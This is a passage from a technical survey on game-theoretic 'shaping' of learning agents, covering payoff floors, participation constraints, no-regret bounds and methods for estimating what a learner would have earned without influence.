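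The other remedy is to raise the baseline, but this leaves less for the principal. In the three-action example, the two parties can together produce at most 1/2 per round. A floor of 1/6 for the learner therefore leaves the principal at most 1/3, which it can get from a fixed contract without shaping. That may be the right outcome here, but in other games a baseline set too high would remove the incentive for shaping that benefits both parties.

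The objection is strongest when the baseline is poor partly because of the shaper's own position. If the shaper is the only employer available, "no contract" means no income, and a floor at that level permits very hard bargains. Estimating the counterfactual better can't correct this, because the estimate may already be accurate.

### Choosing a baseline by situation

A workable rule is to ask what would most probably have happened if the shaper had been barred from using its knowledge of how the learner learns, and to count from their first contact. The answer varies with the relationship:

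| Situation | No-influence policy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The learner could have managed without the shaper | Shaper absent, learner takes its next-best option | The next-best option may be very poor |
| Someone has to play the shaper's part | An ordinary learner of similar skill | Two learners may settle on a bad outcome |
| The shaper made an offer, or a going rate exists | That contract, held fixed | Several contracts may fit |
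| The learner already depends on the shaper | An orderly handover to another partner, alongside the original baseline | Abrupt withdrawal sets the standard too low |
| Both sides entered a contest to win | An opponent that exploits present habits only, or no floor | Exploiting a habit shades into shaping |
| Nobody can model the learner | Security level | Little protection for a capable learner, too strict for a beginner |

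If several policies fit equally well, the baseline should be the one that is best for the learner, because the shaper has more power to arrange matters in its own favour. This will sometimes rule out harmless behaviour. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* acknowledges the same limitation in its own method, which penalises some safe policies because no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete.

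The developer has to record the choice of $\pi_0$ before training starts. Otherwise they can look at the results and pick whichever $\pi_0$ the shaper satisfies. For the free-fall principal, the rule selects the contract at 2/3 because the principal itself offered those terms for half of the rounds. The learner's shortfall is then 1/6 per round.

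## Applying participation constraints from contracts and mechanism design

Once a developer has fixed the no-influence baseline, the floor has the same form as a condition that economists place on nearly every contract they study. The participation constraint, also called individual rationality, requires that a party's expected utility $u$ from a deal be at least its outside option $w$, which is what the party would get without the deal:

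$$\mathbb{E}[u]\ \ge\ w$$

Economists developed the participation constraint for parties that can weigh an offer and turn it down. A learner often can't do either, so someone else has to enforce the constraint.

### Ex ante, interim and ex post

The constraint can apply at three stages. Ex ante, the party knows nothing yet about itself or the world, and the constraint need only hold on average overall. At the interim stage, the party knows its type (private characteristics such as skill or cost), and the constraint must hold on average for each type. Ex post, the party knows how everything turned out, and the constraint must hold for every outcome.

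Suppose that half of all workers are quick and half are slow, that the market is equally likely to be good or bad, and that every worker could earn 2 elsewhere. Three employers offer jobs with these values to the worker, after the cost of effort:

| Offer | Quick, good market | Quick, bad market | Slow, good market | Slow, bad market | Average | Strictest form met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Ex ante |
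| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | Interim |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Ex post |

Offer A is worth 3 on average, but workers who know they are slow expect only 1 and would refuse. Offer B gives both types an expected 3, though a worker who meets a bad market ends up with 0. Offer C leaves every worker with at least 2. An offer that meets the constraint ex post also meets it at the interim stage, and one that meets it at the interim stage also meets it ex ante.

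The payoff floor $U_L(\pi_S)\ge U_L(\pi_0)-\varepsilon$ is an ex ante condition because it compares overall averages. If we treat the learner's starting policy as its type, an interim floor must hold separately for a learner that begins by mostly swerving in Chicken and for one that begins by mostly going straight. An ex post floor must hold in every run.

### Who enforces the constraint

In an ordinary contract, the party that needs the protection enforces it. Slow workers who work out what offer A is worth to them decline it, and the employer gets nothing from them. An employer that wants their work therefore has a reason to offer at least 2, even if nobody supervises it. This works only if the workers can understand the offer and refuse it.

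The learner in the ShapeLLM experiments had neither ability, because its prompt included no proposed terms for how the shaper would treat it and it could not stop playing.

Whoever trains the shaper is then responsible for meeting the constraint, which changes the incentives. In a labour market, a principal that ignores the constraint loses workers, whereas a shaper that ignores it may earn more, and its trainer sees no refusals that would reveal a mistake.

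### The floor a learner enforces for itself

A no-regret learner's average payoff cannot stay below its security level in the long run. Its regret also limits how far below that level the average can be after any given number of rounds. Let $\bar a$ be the mixture that gives each of the shaper's actions the share of rounds in which the shaper played it. By the definition of regret, the learner's average payoff is

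$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L(a^t,b^t)=\max_b u_L(\bar a,b)-\frac{R_T}{T}$$

Now take any mixture $\beta$ of the learner's own actions. The best single action against $\bar a$ earns at least as much as $\beta$ does, and $\beta$ earns at least as much against $\bar a$ as in its worst case:

$$\max_b u_L(\bar a,b)\ \ge\ u_L(\bar a,\beta)\ \ge\ \min_a u_L(a,\beta)$$

If $\beta$ is the mixture with the best worst case, the last term is the security level $v_L$. Hence

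$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_L(a^t,b^t)\ \ge\ v_L-\frac{R_T}{T}$$

With regret of $2\sqrt T$, for example, the learner's guaranteed average payoff per round is 0.2 below its security level after 100 rounds and 0.02 below it after 10,000. The learner does not need to know what the shaper wants.

Regret compares the learner's payoff only with what its own actions would have earned, so it doesn't account for an outside option that isn't one of those actions. In Chicken, a learner that swerves against a shaper that always goes straight earns 1 and has no regret, even if it could have earned 2 by working alone. A designer can fix this by adding an exit action that pays $w$ in any round. The learner can then guarantee itself $w$ by always choosing exit, so $v_L\ge w$, and a no-regret learner averages at least $w-R_T/T$. This is the nearest equivalent of a right to refuse, but it works only if exit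 actually pays $w$ and the learner tries it or is told about it.

The guarantee also gives no useful protection to a learner whose regret stays high, like the ShapeLLM learner in the prisoner's dilemma. A developer cannot assume that a learner is no-regret just because it trains on its own payoffs.

Finally, the baseline may exceed the security level. In the stag hunt, a learner with a partner that hunts stag earns 4. If a shaper always hunts hare instead, the learner's best reply is to hunt hare and earn 1. The learner then has no regret and earns its security level, but it is 3 points below the baseline.

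### Zero-sum games

Regret gives its strongest protection when one player's gain is the other's loss. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, study the shaper's surplus, which is its total payoff above $TV$, where $V$ is the value of the game to the shaper under best play by both sides. They prove that, in expectation,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_S(a^t,b^t)-TV\;=\;R_T-T\Big(V-\min_b u_S(\bar a,b)\Big)$$

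The bracketed term cannot be negative, because no mixture guarantees the shaper more than $V$. The surplus is therefore at most the learner's regret. In a zero-sum game, the surplus equals the learner's loss relative to its security level, so the learner's regret bounds that loss too. The ShapeLLM shaper won 0.99 per round in matching pennies, where $V=0$, so the learner's regret in those test games was at least 0.99 per round.

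A shaper can still extract some surplus under this bound. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider learners that use follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of no-regret algorithms that favours actions with high total payoffs so far and penalises extreme mixtures. With a constant learning rate $\eta$, these learners have regret at most of the order of $1/\eta+\eta T$, or $\sqrt T$ at the best choice of $\eta$. Shapers can extract a surplus of that order in some games. A surplus of $\sqrt T$ over 10,000 rounds would be 100 points, or 0.01 per round.

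In penalty kicks, a kicker can exploit the way a goalkeeper learns. If the kicker mixes evenly between left and right, the goalkeeper does equally well diving either way, so the kicker gains nothing by mixing evenly forever. But if the kicker alternates between favoring left and favoring right, the goalkeeper keeps adjusting to the last change, and the kicker can profit from the adjustments. Random errors in the goalkeeper's records do not generally prevent this.

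Outside zero-sum games, low regret puts no comparable limit on the shaper's payoff, and the shaper's gain need not equal the learner's loss. In the stag hunt, for example, ShapeLLM raised both players' payoffs.

### No swap regret

Against a learner with no swap regret, a shaper gains nothing by changing strategy over time, in other games as well as in contracts. Let $\phi$ be any rule that replaces each of the learner's actions with some action, possibly the same one. The learner's swap regret is

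$$R_T^{\text{swap}}=\max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_L\big(a^t,\phi(b^t)\big)-u_L(a^t,b^t)\Big]$$

A learner is no-swap-regret if its expected swap regret, divided by $T$, tends to zero. Ordinary regret covers only rules that replace every action with the same one. The agent under the free-fall contract had no ordinary regret, but it would have gained 1/12 per round, averaged over all rounds, by replacing action 2 with the costless action 1.

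Deng and colleagues proved that a shaper facing such a learner earns at most its Stackelberg value $V$ per round in the long run. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Across the rounds where the learner played $b$, the shaper's actions form a mixture, and $b$ must be close to a best reply to it, since otherwise the learner would gain by swapping $b$ for another action. The shaper could have committed to that mixture, so it earns at most about $V$ per round in those rounds. The same holds for every other action the learner uses often.

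*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes an algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run average outcomes that an opponent can bring about against it. The paper shows that all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, so a shaper can bring about the same long-run average outcomes against any of them. It also shows that no other algorithm does at least as well for the learner against every possible shaper and clearly better against some. In some games, another algorithm does improve on follow-the-regularized-leader in this way.

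None of this guarantees the learner a minimum payoff, because the Stackelberg outcome may itself be bad for the learner, as it is in Chicken. Deng and colleagues showed that when the learner has only two actions, as in Chicken, every no-regret algorithm also has no swap regret, so the stronger guarantee adds nothing. Infinitely many other algorithms also pass the test of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, including some that offer the shaper extra outcomes from which both sides may gain. Which algorithm is best for the learner depends on the shaper's payoffs, which the learner may not know.

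### Why non-negative payments are not enough

Contracts usually include limited liability, the rule that payments flow only from the principal to the agent. If a single agent can do nothing at no cost, this rule guarantees it a payoff of at least 0 as long as it chooses well. With several learners, the rule guarantees much less, because payments to one learner can change how the others treat the rest.

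Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, study a mediator that watches no-regret players and pays them according to what they do. The mediator picks any pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of definite actions from which neither player gains by deviating alone. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, it pays player $i$

$$p_i=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if both players follow the target}\\ 1+\alpha & \text{if only player } i \text{ follows it}\\ 0 & \text{if player } i \text{ does not}\end{cases}$$

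where $\alpha$ is a small bonus. The larger payment compensates a player for the other's failure to comply.

Chicken shows what this can do to a learner. Suppose that a run would have settled on the learner going straight and the other player swerving, which pays the learner 3. The mediator picks the opposite equilibrium. Payoffs in Chicken span 8 points, from −5 to 3, so the compensation is 8. With $\alpha$ also measured in points, the payoffs including payments are:

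| | Learner's payoff | Other player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Learner swerves, other goes straight (target) | $1+\alpha$ | $3+\alpha$ |
| Learner swerves, other swerves | $10+\alpha$ | 2 |
| Learner goes straight, other goes straight | −5 | $3+\alpha$ |
| Learner goes straight, other swerves | 3 | 1 |

Swerving is now strictly dominant for the learner, and going straight is strictly dominant for the other player, so two no-regret players will learn to play this way. Once both comply, the mediator no longer pays the 8 points, and the learner earns $1+\alpha$ instead of the 3 it would have earned. The learner therefore loses nearly 2 points per round, even though every payment was non-negative, it has no regret, and it earns more than its security level of 1.

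Zhang and colleagues proved that the average payment can shrink to zero as the game goes on. If the players' regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the bounds on the average payment and on the distance from the target both shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving either bound takes sixteen times as many rounds. A total budget that doesn't grow with the length of the game is not always enough.

A mediator that can recommend actions as well as make payments can steer players to more outcomes. In one of their examples, two players get 1 each for matching and −1 each for failing to match, and the mediator wants to minimise their combined payoff. In the worst equilibrium, both players choose at random and average 0. Payments whose average shrinks to zero over time cannot steer the players there alone, but they can when combined with recommendations. A developer who wants to guarantee the learner a minimum payoff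 therefore has to check its total payoff in the game, not just the payments.

### Outside options that only the learner knows

Participation is harder to guarantee when learners' outside options differ and the shaper cannot observe them. Suppose half of a service's learners could earn 1 elsewhere and half could earn 3. If the service promises to match whatever outside option learners report, they will all report 3. If it promises everyone the average of 2, it meets the constraint ex ante but leaves half the learners 1 short.

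One remedy is to release some of the learners who report a high outside option. The service could pay 2 to anyone who reports 1. It could pay 3 to half of those who report 3 and release the other half to their actual outside option. A learner whose option is 1 then gains nothing by overstating it, since an honest report yields 2 and a false one yields $\tfrac12\cdot 3+\tfrac12\cdot 1=2$ on average. A learner whose option is 3 gets 3 whether it is paid or released. The floor now holds for both types, but the service pays the first type more than its outside option and loses some business with the second.

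A learner that does not model the shaper's aims will not exaggerate on purpose, but its owner might. The shaper's developer has an incentive to underestimate, since a low estimate makes the floor easier to meet.

*Mechanism Design by a Politician* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) analyses a proposer who asks a group to fund a public good. Each member privately knows how much they value the good, and that value also affects what they would get if the proposal failed. The participation constraint is ex post, so it must hold for every combination of types, but it covers only the members whose votes the proposer needs. Even among these members, some gain by understating their value and others by overstating it. The proposer can push the rest of the group below their outside options. Sometimes the winning coalition consists of members with high and low values, and those in the middle lose out. A floor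 that covers only most learners would similarly let a shaper choose which learners to make worse off.

Economists usually handle such problems by putting a separate Lagrange multiplier on each type's constraint. Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, explain that this is laborious because the analyst has to guess the form of a continuum of multipliers, solve the problem under that guess and then verify the answer. Their method works directly with the extreme cases of the feasible set. They apply it to delegation, in which a principal lets a better-informed agent choose from a permitted set of actions. They find that in a standard version of the problem, better outside options lead the principal to permit more actions, so respecting a good outside option can mean giving the other party more freedom as well as more money.

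A shaper can learn some payoffs by observing behaviour instead of relying on reports. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a principal can learn the payoffs of no-regret players to any desired precision by varying payments and watching how the players respond. The number of rounds required is polynomial in the size of the game. The method reveals payoffs inside the game, not what a learner could earn elsewhere. A shaper with no interest in guaranteeing a floor can also use it to steer players whose payoffs it did not know in advance.

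### Participation in contract-based reinforcement learning

Several experiments have given learning agents the right to refuse. In Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, a principal offers all agents the same share $\alpha_t$ of the rewards they collect. Each agent then acts, at a fixed cost $c$, or rejects the offer. An agent with payment $b_t$ should accept in state $s_t$ only if some action $a$ satisfies

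$$\mathbb{E}\big[b_t-c+V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\ \big|\ s_t,a\big]\ \ge\ 0$$

where $V_{t+1}$ is what the agent expects to earn afterwards. The condition resembles the interim form, because the agent judges the offer from where it currently stands.

Agents have to learn when to refuse, and this takes time. If the principal learned as fast as they did, it would cut the share to zero before they had learned to reject such offers, and the system would collapse. Tłuczek and colleagues therefore gave the principal a much smaller learning rate. They tested several principals with two agents of different ability in a version of the Coin Game in which an agent gets 1 point for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for the other colour, scaled by its ability. The results are averages over five training runs:

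| Principal | Total wealth | Wealth of the poorest party |
|---|---|---|
| None, agents keep everything | 44.6 | 18.0 |
| Maximises its own wealth | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| Always pays a share of 2/3 | 45.5 | 11.2 |
| Penalised for unequal wealth | 45.5 | 14.7 |

The totals include the principal where there is one. The greedy principal cannot have negative wealth, so the −0.2 belongs to an agent. That agent would have done slightly better by refusing every offer, so it was not fully guaranteed even a payoff of zero by having the right to refuse.

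The last row looks much better, but it also leaves the agents below a floor set at their payoffs without a principal. Three parties shared 45.5 and the poorest averaged 14.7, so no party can have averaged more than $45.5-2\times14.7=16.1$. Without a principal, even the poorer agent averaged 18.0, so splitting the total almost equally among three parties left both agents worse off. In a more complex game of gathering, trading and building, the poorest party averaged 17.7 with the greedy principal, compared with 63.0 for the poorer agent without a principal. A light penalty on inequality raised the poorest party's payoff to 75.5, though the results varied widely between runs.

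Tłuczek and colleagues point out that a principal concerned only with equality can satisfy its objective by making offers nobody will accept, which leaves everyone with nothing and wealth perfectly equal. To prevent this, the objective has to keep part of the principal's own profit.

Comparing agents with their actual previous situation brings the participation constraint closer to a payoff floor. Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made this comparison in Clean-up, a game in which apples grow only while somebody keeps the river clean. The principal could tax the five existing harvesters to pay up to five new cleaners, who earn nothing from cleaning itself. Under an ex ante participation constraint, each harvester had to expect at least what it earned before the change, and each cleaner had to expect at least 0.

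Testing a contract meant training all the agents again, so the researchers could try only a few. After each trial, they updated a statistical model of every harvester's margin over its baseline. They then searched for contracts that the model predicted would serve the principal's objective well and be likely to meet the constraints. For the harvesters, they calculated this likelihood by multiplying the individual probabilities, which makes a high value harder to reach as the number of harvesters grows. Five harvesters at 0.9 each give only 0.59. Multiplying also treats the prediction errors as independent, which is doubtful for harvesters who share one river.

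The best contract recruited five cleaners and taxed harvesters at 4 per cent. Each harvester then earned over 49.96, compared with at most 30.27 before. The cleaners earned 0.28, barely above their minimum. The evidence that the contract benefited the harvesters is much stronger than the evidence that it benefited the cleaners, because the harvesters' minimum came from a measured baseline and the cleaners' from an assumption.

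Small errors in the offer also affect participation. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) relies on non-negative payments and on incentive compatibility, which means that the recommended action is also the agent's best one. A contract that pays slightly too little can switch the agent to a different action, so the paper proposes small extra payments, called nudging, to absorb estimation errors. In its Coin Game experiments, agents trained from scratch under the finished contracts followed the recommendations in about 80 to 90 per cent of states, and payments were just over 30 per cent of the agents' combined welfare. Combined welfare does not show whether each agent earned more than it would have without contracts.

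### When the agent's model of the world is wrong

How well the right to refuse protects an agent depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are. Suppose a task costs an agent 0.4 and has two possible results. The agent believes they are equally likely, but the first occurs only one time in ten. A principal promises 1 for the first result and nothing for the second. The agent expects a net gain of $0.5-0.4=0.1$ and accepts, but its average net gain is $0.1-0.4=-0.3$. An agent with correct beliefs would have required an average payment of at least 0.4, but the principal pays an average of only 0.1.

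Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, studied this problem in small random environments with five states, three actions and three steps, averaging over 20 trials. The principal knew the true dynamics and the agent's mistaken model, and chose the cheapest contract the agent would follow. The mistaken agent was promised more but was actually paid less than an agent that shared the principal's beliefs. It overestimated what it would earn, and the principal did better than under shared beliefs.

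In another experiment, the principal did not know the agent's model and had to infer it from the agent's choices. It started with 300 candidate models, including the correct one, and updated their probabilities over 200 episodes. It converged on the agent's model when episodes had three steps, but with one step it sometimes could not tell similar candidates apart, because the agent rarely visited the states that distinguished them.

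The agent in these experiments never corrected its model, but a learner that relies on its actual payoffs may eventually notice the gap. Until it does, its acceptance is poor evidence that the floor holds. To check, a trainer has to calculate the learner's expected payoff from the true dynamics.

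## Estimating what the learner would have earned without influence

A trainer can look up what the shaped learner earned but has to estimate the no-influence baseline $U_L(\pi_0)$, because the run without influence never happened. Removing the shaper's moves from the records doesn't recover the baseline, because the learner's payoffs determine its updates, which change its later play and therefore how its partner responds.

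Small early differences can grow large in this way. Take two naive learners in Chicken, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the learner and its partner go straight. With the payoffs given earlier, the learner's expected payoff rises with $p$ at the rate $1-7q$, and the partner's rises with $q$ at the rate $1-7p$. One update by each gives

$$p\leftarrow p+\eta(1-7q),\qquad q\leftarrow q+\eta(1-7p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p-q\ \leftarrow\ (1+7\eta)(p-q)$$

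With a step size of 0.01, the gap between the learner's and the partner's probabilities of going straight grows by 7 per cent per update. If the learner starts at 0.15 and the partner at 0.14, then after 50 updates the partner stops going straight, and the learner eventually goes straight in every round and earns 3. If a single early episode had lowered the learner's probability to 0.13, the roles would have reversed and the learner would have earned 1.

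The floor compares averages over many learners, so the experimenter doesn't have to work out which path a particular learner would have taken, which is much harder. The four main ways to estimate the average differ mostly in what the experimenter has to know or control.

### Running a twin learner

If the learner is a program, the most direct method is to copy it. Before the learner first meets the shaper, the experimenter saves its parameters, its memory and the state of its training algorithm. The experimenter then runs two copies from that saved state, one with the shaper and one with a partner that follows $\pi_0$. Over $n$ such pairs, the average payoff of the copies that met the $\pi_0$ partner estimates the baseline, and the average difference in payoff within pairs estimates the effect of shaping.

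This method needs only a learner and an environment that the experimenter can run twice, not a theory of how the learner learns. Every pair requires a second full learning history. However, the baseline doesn't depend on the shaper's policy, so a developer can run the twins once and reuse the result throughout the shaper's training, as long as the learners and $\pi_0$ stay the same.

Shared random seeds make the comparison more precise. Let $X$ be a learner's payoff with the shaper and $Y$ its twin's payoff, each with variance 1. The variance of the average difference over $n$ pairs is

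$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)}{n}=\frac{2-2\rho}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two payoffs. With independent seeds $\rho=0$ and the variance is $2/n$. If both histories use the same random draws and this produces a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to $0.4/n$, so a fifth as many pairs give the same precision.

In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) measured this gain in language-model agents that search for answers to questions. To find out how much a decision had mattered, they re-ran the agent's episode with that decision changed and all later random draws kept the same. The correlation averaged 0.57. Among decisions that made a noticeable difference, the comparison gave the wrong sign for 6.9 per cent with shared draws, compared with 21.7 per cent with independent draws.

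The results depend heavily on how the draws line up. When Surio and colleagues used a single seed for a whole episode, the correlation was only 0.29, because a reply of a different length shifted every draw after it. They got better results by tying each draw to its place in the episode. For a learner in a repeated game, the equivalent is tying each draw to a player, an episode and a round.

The correlation also fell from 0.72 for decisions with almost no effect to 0.21 for those with the largest effects. Shared seeds are therefore likely to help least when shaping changes the learner most. Chicken under ShapeLLM is an extreme case, because nearly all shaped learners earned about 1, so their payoffs could hardly vary along with those of unshaped learners. The estimate is still unbiased then, but it needs more pairs. Surio and colleagues tested the technique on single decisions, and two runs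 have much more time to diverge over a whole history of updates.

When a twin run gives a wrong estimate, it is usually because the twin is not an exact copy of the learner. A twin copied after the shaper's first episode already has some of the shaper's influence in its parameters, and one copied without the state of its training algorithm will update its parameters differently from the original. People and systems that belong to somebody else generally can't be copied.

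### Leaving some learners unshaped

A control group avoids the need for copies. The experimenter randomly assigns each learner either to the shaper or to a partner that follows $\pi_0$, and the average payoff of the second group estimates the baseline. This method requires a record of what the learners earn, but no knowledge of their payoff tables or update rules.

The method is slow because each estimate takes a full learning history, and the control group misses any benefit from the shaper. MacLellan, Stowers and Brady (2024), in *Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning*, add that such experiments usually compare only two or three options, so it is hard to draw conclusions about the others. A developer who later changes $\pi_0$ would need a new control group.

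A more serious problem arises when the two groups interact. Suppose that without a shaper, the learners would hunt stag together and earn 4 each per round. The shaper teaches its group to hunt hare. If control learners spend a fifth of their rounds with shaped ones, they earn nothing in those rounds and average $0.8\times4=3.2$, so the estimated baseline is 0.8 too low. If they spend more than half their rounds with shaped learners, hunting hare becomes their better reply, so the control group switches too and everybody earns 1. The estimated shortfall would then be zero, although shaping has lowered every learner's earnings by 3 points per round.

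The estimate can also be too high. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper might teach its group to cooperate unconditionally. Control learners that meet this group in a fifth of their rounds, and otherwise end up in mutual defection, would average $0.8\times1+0.2\times4=1.6$ instead of 1, so a shaper that did no harm could fail the test.

The usual remedy is to randomise whole communities that have no contact with one another, so that the agent shapes either everyone in a community or no one. This greatly reduces the independent evidence. A thousand learners in ten communities amount to ten observations if the members of each community strongly influence one another.

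### Reweighting logged runs

Sometimes the only data are records of the shaper at work. If the shaper chose its moves at random with known probabilities, some runs will by chance resemble what $\pi_0$ would have done, and the experimenter can give those runs more weight. Let $h^t$ be everything that happened before round $t$, and $X_i$ the learner's average payoff in run $i$. The estimate from $n$ runs is

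$$\hat U_L(\pi_0)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iX_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_0(a_i^t\mid h_i^t)}{\pi_S(a_i^t\mid h_i^t)}$$

The learner's probabilities cancel out of the weight because, given the same history, the learner would respond the same way under either policy. The method therefore needs no model of the learner, but it does need the shaper's exact probabilities for every logged move. If $\pi_0$ is itself a naive learner, the experimenter also has to replay $\pi_0$'s updates to find how likely it would have been to make each move.

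The computation is cheap, but the estimate deteriorates quickly as runs get longer. Suppose $\pi_0$ cooperates half the time and the shaper 60 per cent of the time. The average squared weight for one move is $0.5^2/0.6+0.5^2/0.4\approx1.042$, and over a run this figure multiplies with every move. The weights themselves average 1, so 1,000 logged runs carry roughly as much information as 1,000 divided by the average squared weight:

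| Moves by the shaper | Average squared weight | Effective number of runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3 | 442 |
| 100 | 59 | 17 |
| 500 | 730 million | fewer than one |

A ShapeLLM trial contains 500 moves by the shaper, counting its five parallel games, and a successful shaper usually differs from $\pi_0$ by far more than ten percentage points, so one or two runs would dominate the estimate. If the shaper never makes some move that $\pi_0$ would make, no number of runs is enough to give a reliable estimate.

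Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, dealt with the same difficulty for an agent that tries new policies while keeping its own total reward close to that of a baseline policy. They calculate each weight relative to the mixture of all policies the agent has used so far, which keeps the weight moderate if any one of them resembles the target. They also cap the weights, which reduces the variance but introduces a bias that is always downward when payoffs cannot be negative. A downward bias is the dangerous kind for a payoff floor because it underestimates the baseline.

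The theoretical error margins were still very wide. In a 300-step task of driving a car up a hill, where the baseline policy earned 17, Daoudi and colleagues had to clip the margins at 20 to keep the agent from becoming too cautious. The agent never broke its constraint in that experiment, but the clipped margins were no longer proven to hold. For larger problems, they replaced reweighting with fitted estimates of each policy's value.

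A developer who controls the logging can cap the importance weights at 10 by having the shaper follow $\pi_0$ in a randomly chosen tenth of all runs and computing the weights relative to the resulting mixture. But those runs are also a control group, so the developer could simply average the learner's earnings in them to estimate what it would have earned without influence.

### Fitting a model of the learner

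The remaining method is to model how the learner learns. The experimenter infers the learner's starting state from its recorded behaviour, fits an update rule to the same records, and simulates the learner against $\pi_0$. Once the model exists, trying another $\pi_0$ takes almost no extra work. But the model may fail when $\pi_0$ takes the learner into situations that the records don't cover.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* tested this approach on simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers could look up. They trained on three quarters of 10,000 sequences, each containing ten recommendations and choices. One neural network estimated a user's initial preferences from that user's later choices. A second network started from this estimate and predicted how the preferences would have developed under another recommender, one simulated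 choice at a time. The records contained no true counterfactuals, so the researchers trained the second network to reproduce each user's actual history from the estimated initial preferences.

The networks predicted preferences under recommenders like those in the training data nearly as well as an exact calculation with full knowledge of the users. They did somewhat worse at predicting what the same users would have preferred under a random recommender. The researchers think this is probably because errors in the inferred starting point carry over into the prediction, and because the data had not come from the random recommender. The test was still fairly easy, because half of the training data came from a recommender that behaved exactly like the random one 80 per cent of the time.

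The researchers also used the fitted model to score finished recommenders. The score adds up how much users' choices would appeal to their current preferences, to their initial preferences and to the preferences they would have had under the random recommender:

| Recommender | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for engagement only | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained with a penalty for shifting preferences | 16.05 | 14.87 |

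The model ranked the two recommenders correctly, which is enough to choose between them. But a payoff floor depends on the size of the difference, which the model estimated at 5.96 when it was really 9.72. The largest error was in the counterfactual part of the first recommender's score, which the model estimated at 2.05 when the true value was −1.09. When the researchers trained an engagement-only recommender inside the fitted model instead of with the simulated users, its estimated score was 7.17 but its true score was 3.36.

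Later work has modelled other kinds of learners. MacLellan and colleagues used records from a computer tutor that teaches fractions. Their model solves the problems itself and learns from the tutor's hints and corrections. They adjusted its initial skills and a few settings, such as how often it guesses, until its pattern of right and wrong answers resembled a particular student's. When they fitted the model to the first five problems from each of 15 students, it predicted the students' results on the next 15 problems better than a generic model did.

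They then simulated how two of the students, one strong and one weak, would have done if the problems had come in a different order. The model predicted that the weak student's errors would fall to about 20 per cent by the third additional attempt at each skill if the tutor grouped similar problems at first and gradually mixed them, but only by the fifteenth if the tutor mixed problems throughout. These predictions are plausible and agree with an earlier finding that students make fewer errors while practising on grouped problems. But neither student worked through the alternative order, so the data cannot confirm them, and a model that predicts how a student will do on the next problems under the same teaching may still be wrong about different teaching.

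A more cautious approach is to keep several models. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) studies a mediator that pays agents to change their behaviour without knowing how they learn. The mediator has a finite list of candidate update rules and can simulate each one as often as it likes, but it gets only one run with the real agents. It therefore chooses a strategy that bases each payment on everything observed so far and does best on average over the candidates. The guarantees assume that the true rule is on the list.

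One could use the same list to estimate a baseline by simulating $\pi_0$ with every candidate that fits the learner's record. Averaging the results would be a mistake because it could set the floor too low. If three candidates remain and give baselines of 1.0, 1.4 and 2.2, the average is about 1.53, which would permit a shortfall of 0.67 if the third candidate is the true one. Setting the floor at the highest baseline, 2.2, would prevent this shortfall.

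A small control group can correct a fitted model. Let $f(x)$ be the model's prediction of the unshaped payoff for a learner with starting characteristics $x$. With $N$ learners in all and $m$ of them chosen at random to remain unshaped, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat U_L(\pi_0)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x_i)+\frac1m\sum_{j\in\text{control}}\big(Y_j-f(x_j)\big)$$

where $Y_j$ is what control learner $j$ actually earned. If the experimenter fitted the model on other data and the groups don't interact, this estimate is unbiased however poor the model is, and a good model makes it more precise than the control group alone. Statisticians have long used corrections of this kind, but none of the studies above applied one to a learner that another agent was shaping.

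### What behaviour reveals about payoffs

Estimating the baseline takes more than a fitted model of behaviour, because the baseline is a payoff. A shaper that knows the learner's payoffs can get very close to its own Stackelberg value. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) proved that without knowing those payoffs, no shaper can do this against every no-regret learner in every game, even if it knows that the learner is no-regret.

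Their proof uses two games that look the same to the shaper. With one free parameter set to 0.1, the payoffs are:

| Moves | Shaper's payoff in both games | Learner's payoff, game 1 | Learner's payoff, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper up, learner left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaper up, learner right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shaper down, learner left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaper down, learner right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

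In game 1 the learner always prefers right, so the shaper's Stackelberg value is 0.1, which it gets by always playing down. In game 2 the shaper could earn 0.5 by mixing evenly between up and down, which makes left a best reply. Suppose the learner plays right as long as the shaper plays down almost all the time, and switches to a standard no-regret algorithm if the shaper deviates too often. This learner has vanishing regret in both games. A shaper that does well in game 1 will observe exactly the same behaviour in game 2, so it will keep playing down and earn 0.1 instead of 0.5. A shaper that experimented enough to tell the games apart would lose a fixed amount per round in game 1.

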